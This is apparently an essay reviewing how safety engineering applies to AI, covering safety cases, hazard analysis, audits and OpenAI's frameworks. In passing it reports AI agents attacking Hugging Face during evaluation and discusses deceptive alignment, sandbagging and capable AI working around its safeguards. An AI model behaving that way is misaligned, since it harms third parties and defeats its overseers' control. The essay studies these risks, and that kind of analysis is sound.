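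In her view, the most important confusion is between alignment and safety. To engineers, a requirement is a statement of what a system should do for its users, so value alignment, the goal of matching a system to human values, is a kind of requirement. Safety also covers the harm a system does while meeting all its requirements.

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that calms anxious patients, and gets one that does this very well. Some patients with chest pain feel reassured and stay at home. The assistant did what the clinic intended, but the clinic still needed a risk assessment because calming patients can itself be dangerous. A safety engineer would have added a separate requirement that the assistant send anybody with certain symptoms to a doctor, however much it alarms them. Khlaaf argues that by treating alignment as safety, AI developers have been able to "abdicate" the job of setting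 such requirements.

She finds the same trouble with individual techniques:

- Some AI researchers proposed failure modes and effects analysis for machine learning. The method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic: a flaw in the design produces them, and they go away only when someone changes the design.
- In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use "red teaming" for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to boundary testing or stress testing.
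- Others proposed ranking AI harms with DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats. Khlaaf notes that its scores are subjective even in security, and that such schemes rank single vulnerabilities without examining the design.

She worries that readers may take these terms as assurances. A regulator who reads that a company has red-teamed its model, for example, might assume that someone has tested the company's defences.

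Khlaaf's criticisms of how particular terms are used are hard to fault, but safety engineers use terms less consistently than she suggests. Khlaaf, like Bloomfield and Rushby, separates safety from security, while Leveson (2024) combines them in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*. Leveson defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. She counts leaked information and a damaged reputation as losses, and includes intentional losses, "so security included". The AI community's use of "safety" for almost any harm, which Bloomfield and Rushby noted, seems similar to Leveson's. Khlaaf also concedes that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across engineering standards.

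Safety engineers were also slow to take up the idea that a system can do harm while working as intended. The car industry, which may have overlooked the problem, only recently wrote a standard for it, called "safety of the intended functionality."

Alignment researchers have a further answer, based on Yampolskiy and Fox's doubts about barriers. A capable system with the wrong goals may work around the safety functions its makers add. Those functions would then work only in a system that was already aligned, so alignment would be more than one requirement among many. Khlaaf wrote about the models of early 2023 and did not consider this case. Her distinction between alignment and safety still holds, since an aligned system can do harm, but the two are harder to separate than in a car.

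### A boundary around a general-purpose model

Khlaaf proposes using operational design domains, as developers of self-driving cars already do. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets, so developers specify the road types and weather it is designed for and assess the risks within those limits. She argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such limits, because it has too many applications.

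She thinks AI developers have made the task needlessly hard by first trying to evaluate models for every conceivable use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no regulator has a procedure for certifying vehicles in general. A company should therefore assess a general model once for each intended use.

Khlaaf's scheme has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. She splits the "human in the loop" into nine possible roles because companies often mention such a person without explaining what that person does. The analyst must consider every entry, even those that look harmless, and then grade each hazard by probability and severity, using tables that build on an earlier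 hazard analysis of a code-writing model.

The lists contain 17 applications, eight kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics. Checking each kind of person against each characteristic would mean considering 152 pairs for one application and 2,584 for all of them, though most would take seconds. For a hospital that wants to summarise patients' records with a language model, this is ordinary work and probably worth doing. The company that made the model is in a different position, because its customers choose the application after release. The proposal therefore suits developers who use an existing model better than the model's maker, and it leaves open whether anyone could write a specification for a general agent.

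Khlaaf acknowledges two other limits. Developers cannot easily decide how much risk of a given harm to tolerate when nobody can quantify the new kinds of failure. And most of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's designer determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Khlaaf concludes that developers should narrow the domain, though an AI researcher could quote the same passage to argue that frontier AI is a new problem.

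Khlaaf's advice also conflicts with Leveson's. She recommends the Department of Defense's system-safety standard and a risk index that multiplies probability by severity, though she also wants STPA. Leveson writes that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not work for software or new technology, and that two scientific evaluations of it found results that varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. "All accidents I have seen had a PRA that showed they could not happen," she adds. Dobbe agrees, and includes the limits of PRA among the seven lessons in his chapter.

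Leveson is also promoting her own method, STPA. She claims in her slides that hundreds of evaluations have all favoured it, which is hard to reconcile with her remark elsewhere that scientific comparisons are only beginning. Even so, an AI company that wanted to follow safety engineering would get conflicting advice from the field's two best-known sources about whether to calculate probabilities.

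### Warnings that somebody has to answer

The safety engineer who asked in a forum post why his profession was absent from AI safety has designed safety cases, attended police-led investigations of failure sites, and now works largely on autonomous machines. He also argues that the nuclear and aerospace industries are safer because of their institutions, not because their engineers are cleverer or more careful. Those institutions were built on the assumption that complex systems fail in ways no individual can predict. Someone independent challenges the designers, and the people who make safety-critical decisions must show that they are competent and answer for those decisions in law.

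He wants AI companies to say who can halt a release, what evidence they need before one, how much uncertainty they will tolerate, and what happens to dissent when a launch would make money. He argues that nobody would accept a new type of reactor just because its owner's staff had tested it extensively and published a policy on responsible scaling. He says benchmarks and red-teaming reveal harms but are not assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby also call testing insufficient on its own in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

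An outside investigator can identify company failures that an internal investigation might miss. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most newspapers focused on the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It traced all three failures to the company's safety culture.

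Dobbe's chapter explains why such checks must continue after launch. The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen found that systems drift towards higher risk, and that defences decay fastest when people are under pressure to cut costs. Audits, accident investigations and reporting schemes can catch the drift, provided that staff do not fear blame for what they report. Dobbe gives Boeing as an example of a culture that went wrong. Its managers bypassed checks on the 737 MAX in their hurry to compete, and two of the aircraft crashed. Other fields treat aviation as a model, but its institutions evidently do not guarantee safety.

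The forum post is one person's testimony, and it gives little detail about AI companies. The writer reports that some AI organisations he spoke to doubted that system safety applied to their work, but he does not name them. He also writes that, as far as he and his peers know, nobody uses the discipline in AI safety in a meaningful way. That conflicts with the claim, also from a forum, that experienced safety analysts work with the UK AI Security Institute. Both writers may be honest, since a practitioner outside the institute would not necessarily know about those analysts.

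He is more credible because he also criticises his own side. Many safety professionals, he writes, underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume that their frameworks will transfer cleanly, and many refuse to accept that AI risk is a problem at all. Few safety engineers seem to know AI. In August 2024, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list complained, in the thread *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, that of the people they knew who were working on one standard, perhaps one or two had any experience of AI technology before they started. The contributor compared this to teaching people to build compilers without knowing how to parse a formal language. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, asked their colleagues whether the profession could realistically extend its idea of safety to cover the moral, social and economic harms of AI.

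AI companies could reply that safety institutions are expensive and that a rival who skips them will get ahead. A commenter on the same forum raised this problem when others recommended a safety culture, and asked who would enforce one. The objection is fair, but it supports the engineer's case, since aviation relies on regulators to require certification rather than on airlines' goodwill. The Knight essay argues that companies monitor themselves poorly because they lack independence, and recommends that policymakers bring outside experts into decisions about risk.

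This criticism applies to AI companies and to the governments that might regulate them. It is a weak criticism of a doctoral student who studies the internals of neural networks, because she has no power to appoint an accident investigator.

### What AI safety researchers took from other industries

The people who built the field's first research programmes took little from safety engineering, as the papers of 2012 and 2016 show. Later researchers read more of it. Hendrycks's textbook has a chapter on it, Open Philanthropy reportedly commissioned case studies on aviation and nuclear regulation, and the organisers of the Berkeley conference in November 2024 invited papers on how to "adapt best practices from other industries". Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper in response to that invitation.

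Leveson's methods have also reached AI safety research. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses her theory of accidents and its hazard analysis to map how people could lose control of an AI system. It is meant as a practical guide for risk managers. In a 2026 talk at the Technical AI Safety Conference, later written up as *Engineering a safer world*, a speaker recommended her book and made "safety is a system property" the first lesson. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, calls the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering "increasingly popular".

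Khlaaf's paper is similar evidence, because researchers must have come across failure modes and effects analysis to misapply it. By 2026, the field as a whole is no longer simply ignorant of safety engineering, though many of the people in it may still be.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks the public misunderstands the field. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) draws on her review, with Gyevnar, of 383 papers. Very few of them dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy. She argues that talk of extinction sidelines the engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems. But the review is weak evidence about the frontier companies, the critics' main target.

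Kasirzadeh also answers people who doubt that present-day fixes could ever scale to a superintelligent machine. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that aircraft inspection improved through decades of learning from failures. That is true of aircraft, but learning from failures is the fly–fix–fly approach, which the missile engineers could not rely on. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI are in the same position as the missile engineers, so they have more reason than most to want system safety, which tries to find hazards before the first accident.

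An AI safety researcher who had read everything on system safety in 2016 would have come away with better questions about people, organisations and residual risk, but no working method for a neural network. Leveson tells her profession that its traditional tools do not work on today's complex, software-heavy systems and that there is "no way to extend them". She includes fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment among those tools, so on her view the nuclear risk assessments among Open Philanthropy's case studies would be the wrong thing to copy. Her 2024 slides give machine learning as an example of a new technology to which researchers might extend STPA. Dobbe also calls it naive to think that AI developers could apply his strategies in a straightforward way.

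The safety engineering ideas that AI safety researchers borrowed from 2024 to 2026 have a different weakness. They appear in textbook chapters, frameworks, case studies and talks, and AI companies don't have to act on any of them.

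## Document comparisons: AI companies' safety arguments against established assurance practice

The safety case is the closest to a binding commitment among the ideas that AI safety has borrowed from engineering, because AI companies have written it into their own policies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases into its development process. It is also easy to check how closely AI companies follow engineering practice here, because engineers have argued for decades about what a safety case must contain.

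### How the safety case came into AI

Two papers from 2024 brought safety cases into AI safety research. Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed them for advanced AI and noted that six British industries use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, took its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and its precedents from nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles.

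The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year. Its researchers have since helped to write sketches of them, including one arguing that a model is unable to carry out serious cyberattacks and another arguing that its operators could control it even if it tried to do harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models with the wrong goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

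Buhl and colleagues closely follow the established form of a safety case. The case sets objectives, such as keeping a risk below a stated level, and uses evidence to argue that the system meets them under stated conditions. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides, assuming that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. The company must show both that it followed its own safety policy and that following the policy makes the system safe enough.

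The sample case from Buhl and colleagues shows how hard this is. Its objective is a probability below one in ten million per year (10⁻⁷) that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence includes an evaluation report, a consultation with experts, a report from outside red-teamers and a forecast of how later improvements might raise the model's abilities. It is hard to see how any of this could support a number that small. By the 3/*n* rule, showing it by observation alone would take about 30 million years without such an event (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷). Buhl and colleagues offer the sample only to show the form, and do not claim that a case like it would be sound even for near-term systems.

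The two papers also define catastrophe differently. Clymer and colleagues start at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues write of hundreds of billions of dollars or tens of thousands of deaths. For the US Department of Defense, one death or $10 million in losses is enough. Someone who moves from a weapons programme's hazard log to an AI safety case will therefore find that the death threshold for the same word is at least a thousand times higher.

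### A missing step between claim and evidence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compared this new literature with established assurance practice. They work at the University of York, where Habli has worked for years on safety cases for machine learning and Morgan teaches law. Their appendix lists 13 documents, including Clymer's and Buhl's papers, sketches from the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose these as illustrations, so the list can't be used to estimate how common any fault is. They report that none of the listed research had been formally peer reviewed.

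AI researchers justified using safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. The argument is that this justification no longer holds if the AI versions leave out what makes safety cases work in those industries.

One of their examples, from the sketch about cyberattacks, places evidence directly beneath the claim that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. Any mistakes would be in that missing argument. Suppose a model attempts 40 hacking tasks and fails them all. The result supports the claim that it failed those tasks on that day. Concluding that it poses "no risk" also requires arguing that the tasks resemble what criminals attempt, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that nobody will attach better tools to it next month. Reviewers can challenge each of those statements if they are written down.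 Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction between "something measured" and "something useful", and want every step from one to the other to rest on a stated theory.

Two of the York complaints are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but an opposing case could still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to invent structured safety cases, recommend "counter-cases" that argue the contrary, because people who write safety cases tend to look for confirmation. Feakins and colleagues also expect the term "national security safety case" to surprise safety engineers, since safety and security have been separate domains. Yet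 the British body that advises on protective security has for some time promoted the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe".

### Cases written at the end

The York group's most important criticism is that a safety case, like a hazard log, should stay open from first concept to disposal. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a "deployment window" and said they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example, though they mention that some industries write the case before building the system.

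As Feakins and colleagues read it, the argument then becomes that a model is safe to release because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Nobody would accept that argument for an aircraft. Engineers test how propellers withstand bird strikes, but their safety argument rests mostly on decisions they made much earlier. For an AI model, those decisions might include which material to filter out of the training data, and whether to adopt an architecture that performs better but conceals the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that people or automatic monitors could otherwise read.

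An incident in July 2026 strengthened this criticism. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being evaluated, and a safety case about a release decision would not have covered the attack.

Some later AI work does look at earlier stages. Benjamin Hilton and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute discussed risk assessment during development and asked how far today's training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues give this work some credit, but object to its use of separate pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", because a safety case is valuable for showing the whole. They also object to the implication that arguments from an organisation's culture suit only less capable systems. They suspect the opposite, because the less anyone understands a model, the more its safety depends on the people handling it.

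The narrow version has already misled other AI researchers. Dillon Bowen and three colleagues argued that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. They took a British defence standard to mean that evaluators need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". But the Ministry of Defence expects its suppliers to keep reassessing equipment until it is decommissioned.

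### From top claim to evidence

Feakins and colleagues then sketch a safety argument of their own in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents a safety case as a tree. Three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to evidence from 2014. A "goal" in the tree is a claim, a "strategy" explains how the claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a "solution" at the bottom points to data or a test result. Because a solution can't itself be a claim, GSN rules out the shortcut in the cyberattack sketch.

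Their tree has four levels:

- The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Notes attached to it define the terms.
- The argument proceeds by hazardous event. They take two: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' goals while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- For each event, the claim is that developers control it, and they argue this separately for development, for deployment and for the period after deployment.
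- Each of those claims ends in evidence from published research, such as work on filtering training data, on classifiers that block harmful requests, and on a training method that cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent.

A critic can start at the top of a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram and ask at each branch whether the lower claims are enough to support the one above. If nothing supports the claim that developers would notice a deceptive model after release, for example, that branch is visibly empty. GSN also has symbols for unfinished parts of the argument and for places where a separate argument explains how confident the writer is.

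The sketch is a template and proves nothing about any actual model, since its evidence comes from papers about different systems. Its two hazards are examples rather than the results of a hazard analysis. Its top goal is stronger than an engineer would normally write, because "does not lead to catastrophic impact" omits "acceptably" and so allows no residual risk.

Feakins and colleagues work through an example of residual risk elsewhere in the paper, but they misidentify the risk that remains. In the example, a model knows about weapons because its training data covered them, and developers cannot remove all of that. They train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so they add training in which the model reasons about its safety rules. The "risk owner" may then accept the risk that human feedback has made the model more sycophantic.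 Sycophancy is a real side effect and belongs in a hazard log, but the remaining risk is that somebody still gets help with a weapon, and that risk needs an owner too.

Extinction raises a deeper difficulty for them, because if risk is severity combined with probability, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that the British ALARP test solves this, since it lets a company stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the company could never stop unless somebody put a finite value on the catastrophe.

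### The steps before the argument

A safety case comes last in the engineering process, and Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers are skipping much of the work that should come before it. They describe the process in eight steps, shown here with their autopilot example.

| Step | For an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the crew, sensors and how they fail |
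| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Analyse hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including new ones |
| 6. Specify how it works | The design of the autopilot |
| 7. Implement and verify | Code reviews, analysis and tests against the specification |
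| 8. Make the assurance case | An argument that all of this is enough |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed at verification, even though verification methods are elementary and slow. They trace every accident to problems in validating requirements or in the steps that feed into validation. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its specification, but the requirements did not address the failure of a single sensor.

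Most of the safety work AI companies publish is model testing, which is part of verification. Bloomfield and Rushby read the corporate and national frameworks of 2024 and found weak forms of assurance such as red-teaming, with problems fixed by adjusting the model. They compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They also wanted independent guards, which are simple, well-understood components that check what the model does and can stop it. The most rigorous proposal they found, a research programme called "Guaranteed Safe AI", covered only the environment, the safety requirements and verification, and left out hazard analysis. They rank hazard analysis, validation and the assurance case as the hardest and most failure-prone parts of the process.

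OpenAI chooses which risks to track in a way quite unlike a hazard analysis. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI put sandbagging (a model underperforming on purpose) and the undermining of safeguards on a list for further research.

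These criteria are a reasonable way to allocate a testing budget, but a poor way to decide what belongs in a hazard log. Safety engineers log hazards even when nobody can measure them yet. If anything, a severe hazard that nobody can measure deserves more attention, and engineers usually respond by designing around it.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the selection of hazards is too narrow in another way, because the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit concentrate on malicious users of very advanced systems. They also worry about AI that is only fairly good, which might do people's jobs badly or fill the world with mediocre information without anyone intending harm. Minor harms can become intolerable when a product repeats them on a vast scale.

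They also explain why some arguments are stronger than others. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this argument is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. AI researchers' "inability" arguments similarly claim that a model lacks what a catastrophe would need. But a physicist can calculate how much fissile material a bomb needs, while testers have to infer a model's limits from tasks it failed, so the problem of the 40 hacking tasks remains.

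### Where a model's safety case would fit

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, York researchers Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative, an argument they call balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli is also an author of the York critique, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

The BIG argument has four modules. The ethics module, at the top, covers who benefits from the system and who bears its risks, and it rules out arrangements in which one group bears only risks. Below it, the system module covers the hospital, vehicle or service in which the AI is used. The system module rests on one or both of the remaining modules, one for models trained for a single purpose and the other for general-purpose models.

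Their example of a satellite that looks for wildfires shows how the levels connect. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the engineers require the whole service to place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, report it within three hours of its start, and detect 95 per cent of the fires that the instrument captures. The other hazard is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place, so the service may raise no more false alerts than the existing one, which averages 52 a month. The engineers decide what the neural network must achieve only after setting these requirements. A developer who began with the network might have reported 95 per cent accuracy without knowing whether that met the emergency services' needs.

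The guidance for general-purpose models is much thinner. Habli and colleagues refer the reader to the templates that AI safety researchers have begun to write, the same kind of work that the York critique judged inadequate, and make them one component of a larger case. They observe that a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon causes harm only in combination with a person who has hostile intent and the necessary materials, so the argument has to cover society as well as the model. This is correct, but the developer can gather evidence about the model far more easily than about all its possible users.

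### Who checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) surveys how outsiders assess AI companies and compares this with auditing in aviation, finance, food and consumer products. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only through its public interface, as customers do. They tested a model once, while the company kept changing it. They looked mainly at models and seldom at how companies made safety decisions, and they depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

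Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend that the leading developers soon move to level 2, which would give auditors more access to confidential information and extend the audit to the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. One of the first audits they count at level 1 is METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. METR evaluates AI models, and three of the paper's authors work there. Others work for organisations that would sell or promote audits. The authors therefore have an interest in the audits they recommend, though their assessment of current practice may still be right.

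The levels are easy to confuse with two other scales. A safety integrity level in a chemical plant limits how often a protective function may fail. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels depend on what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues see the companies' levels as possible counterparts to integrity levels, but note that an industry standard usually defines an integrity level, whereas each AI company defines its own.

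An auditor also needs criteria to check a company against. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies with the law in four areas: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Company policies and the frontier AI laws of California and New York fully covered only information security, and the two state laws left out the fourth area altogether. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covered the first three areas and partly covered the fourth. Many of the details that an aviation auditor would look up in a standard therefore do not exist for AI, and an auditor may have to check a company against its own promises.

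Voluntary standards can matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. Similarly, an AI company that skipped hazard analysis might have a poor defence if it argued that no other company does it. The paper also argues that documentation has helped aviation. The software standard DO-178C requires developers to record and trace their work throughout the software's life, which lets regulators audit it and gives a careful developer evidence to present if an accident happens.

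### Paper safety

Some AI safety researchers think the field should not be writing safety cases. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if AI progresses quickly, and that writing them has bad "epistemic effects". He wanted companies to publish risk reports instead. The concern about epistemic effects is understandable, because a person whose task is to show that a system is safe knows the conclusion before collecting the evidence and will find it hard to write that the system is dangerous.

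Safety engineers have the same complaint, which they call "paper safety", and the inquiry into the loss of the RAF's Nimrod made it famous. They also use the word "shelf-ware" for safety cases that nobody opens again. Leveson objects to safety cases in general for related reasons. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance.

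Greenblatt and the York group therefore agree on much of the diagnosis. Feakins and colleagues treat his objection as support for their own argument. In their view, a case assembled just before release invites paper safety, while one developed with the system accumulates evidence about risk throughout. This partly answers him, because a team that has kept a hazard log for two years will find it harder to forget the awkward entries. But it doesn't remove the incentive, and the Nimrod's flawed safety case came out of established defence practice.

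It doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about speed either. If nobody can make a convincing case in the time available, the rule that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise requires the company to wait. With a risk report, it could go ahead and admit how dangerous that is. Engineers in a regulated industry seldom face this choice, because the regulator makes it for them. AI companies do, and a mandatory safety case might give them a reason to lower the standard for a convincing argument until they could meet it. A company can write Greenblatt's kind of report honestly even when its system is unsafe, but publishing the report doesn't stop the company from going ahead.

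### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has moved quickly towards the engineers' position, at least on paper. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates its practices to Californian and European rules. The framework lists ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, among its influences. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. This timing fits the pattern that the York group criticised.

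After the summer's incidents, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover what the model learns and how developers contain and monitor it. They include tamper-proof records of agents' activity, which would be familiar to accident investigators, and an alert that automatically pauses a training run, which would be familiar to plant operators. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

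Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before internal use and again before public release. It described several layers of protection, so that the failure of one need not lead to harm, and teams of the company's strongest models that try to break out of containment. This goes well beyond what Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024. OpenAI also cited its decision to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. An internal advisory group "may" review the company's decisions, which falls short of a commitment to do so, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither body is as independent as an assurance engineer would want.

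On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building systems beyond an agreed threshold (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers and requires a decision before construction, which is roughly what the York group had asked for.

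The proposal is weaker on outside checks. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI published, which came from its internal code. The company also did not settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Its separate proposal for international safety standards, described in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release. A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator who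 can refuse permission, whereas under these proposals an AI company that wrote a poor safety case would still decide for itself whether to go ahead.

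## Theoretical arguments: whether the expertise carries over to frontier AI

Requiring AI companies to write safety cases would do little good if nobody could write a convincing one for a frontier model. Many AI safety researchers expect that nobody could, for four reasons. They argue that nobody can specify in advance what a very capable AI should do, that the AI might work against its own safeguards, that no feasible amount of testing can show its failures are rare enough, and that a backup built from the same model would probably fail along with it. Reliability engineers worked out the third and fourth points decades before anyone built a frontier model, so those points are weak evidence that the profession has nothing to offer.

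### Saying what the machine should do

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued for engineering practice on Twitter. In 2021 he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes that a group of otherwise very smart people" had ever made. He was criticizing people worried about extinction, and he counted himself among them. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody in alignment wanted to write a specification, meaning a statement of what a system must and must not do that is precise enough to check the system against. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out particular behaviours and acceptable error for each area of use.

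Steven Byrnes, one of the people Achiam had in mind, answered him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and an instrument that had to work inside the Sun's corona. He did early-stage design himself and doesn't claim to be an expert, but he describes his colleagues' work well. They knew exactly what a device was for and what conditions it would meet, and they could predict its performance from the tolerances of its components. Besides showing whether the device passed, their tests produced masses of measurements, which the engineers compared with their predictions to find anything they had left out.

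Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a very able person, whose owner wants it to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. At the old firm, a specification might require a sensor to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within a stated noise limit. Nobody could write an equivalent specification for the AGI. In 1994 neither Bezos nor anyone else knew how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed. The AGI would be valuable because it worked out what to do when its owner could not, and it would do so too fast for anyone to check each decision.

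Despite these objections, Byrnes thinks that AGI researchers must somehow find an equivalent of the engineers' practices. The corona instrument had to work the first time it reached the corona, and he thinks the first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power will also have to behave well on the first attempt. He calls the engineers' practices the "bare minimum" for getting anything to work the first time in a very new situation, and he thinks the task is hopeless without them and still very difficult with them. The equivalent for AGI would probably specify its motives rather than its actions, but he admits that he does not know what it would look like. He also thinks that Achiam blamed the wrong people. To the extent that the complaint is right, he thinks the fault lies with OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI, which have neither the culture nor the time for such work.

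A safety engineer could accept nearly all of this and still object that Byrnes has picked the hardest kind of specification. Engineers can specify what must not happen without specifying everything a system should do. A commenter on the essay made this point using Leveson's STPA and the example of a device that lightning must not strike. The designer does not need to plan the device's every movement, only to treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state the system must prevent.

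Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a clever AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it follows only to the letter, however long the list is. If the AI follows the spirit of the list instead, one line saying "Don't do bad things" would do as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys either.

The dilemma is a good argument about rules that the AI has to interpret, but the thunderstorm rule is different because somebody other than the device can check whether it is outdoors. Suppose a company forbids its AI agent to pay out more than £10,000 without a person's approval, and the bank's software blocks larger payments. The block works whether or not the agent understands the rule or is willing to obey it. The agent could still make a hundred payments of £9,999, so the company would also need a daily limit. But an analyst can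 look for such loopholes in the payment system, which people designed, without examining the model.

Each of these limits makes the agent less useful, and an AI running a whole company under them would have to ask permission again. The reply therefore works well for an agent with a bounded job but badly for the autonomous founder. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, a 2022 post by someone slightly familiar with safety practice in oil and gas, tried out risk matrices and other standard tools and similarly concluded that they suit bounded engineering problems and may be relevant only to fairly predictable AI tools. The post also assumed that AI would improve slowly enough for people to learn from a series of increasingly serious accidents, an assumption Byrnes rejects.

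Engineers would add that the founder is a poor candidate for certification. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system can be dependable "in all respects and under all conditions", so a claim of dependability has to state what it covers. On that view, nobody can call a machine safe without being able to write a specification for it, and the sensible decision is not to release it. Byrnes might well agree, but he also expects companies to build it anyway because so much money is at stake. Engineers who advise against release would then need someone with the power to enforce that advice.

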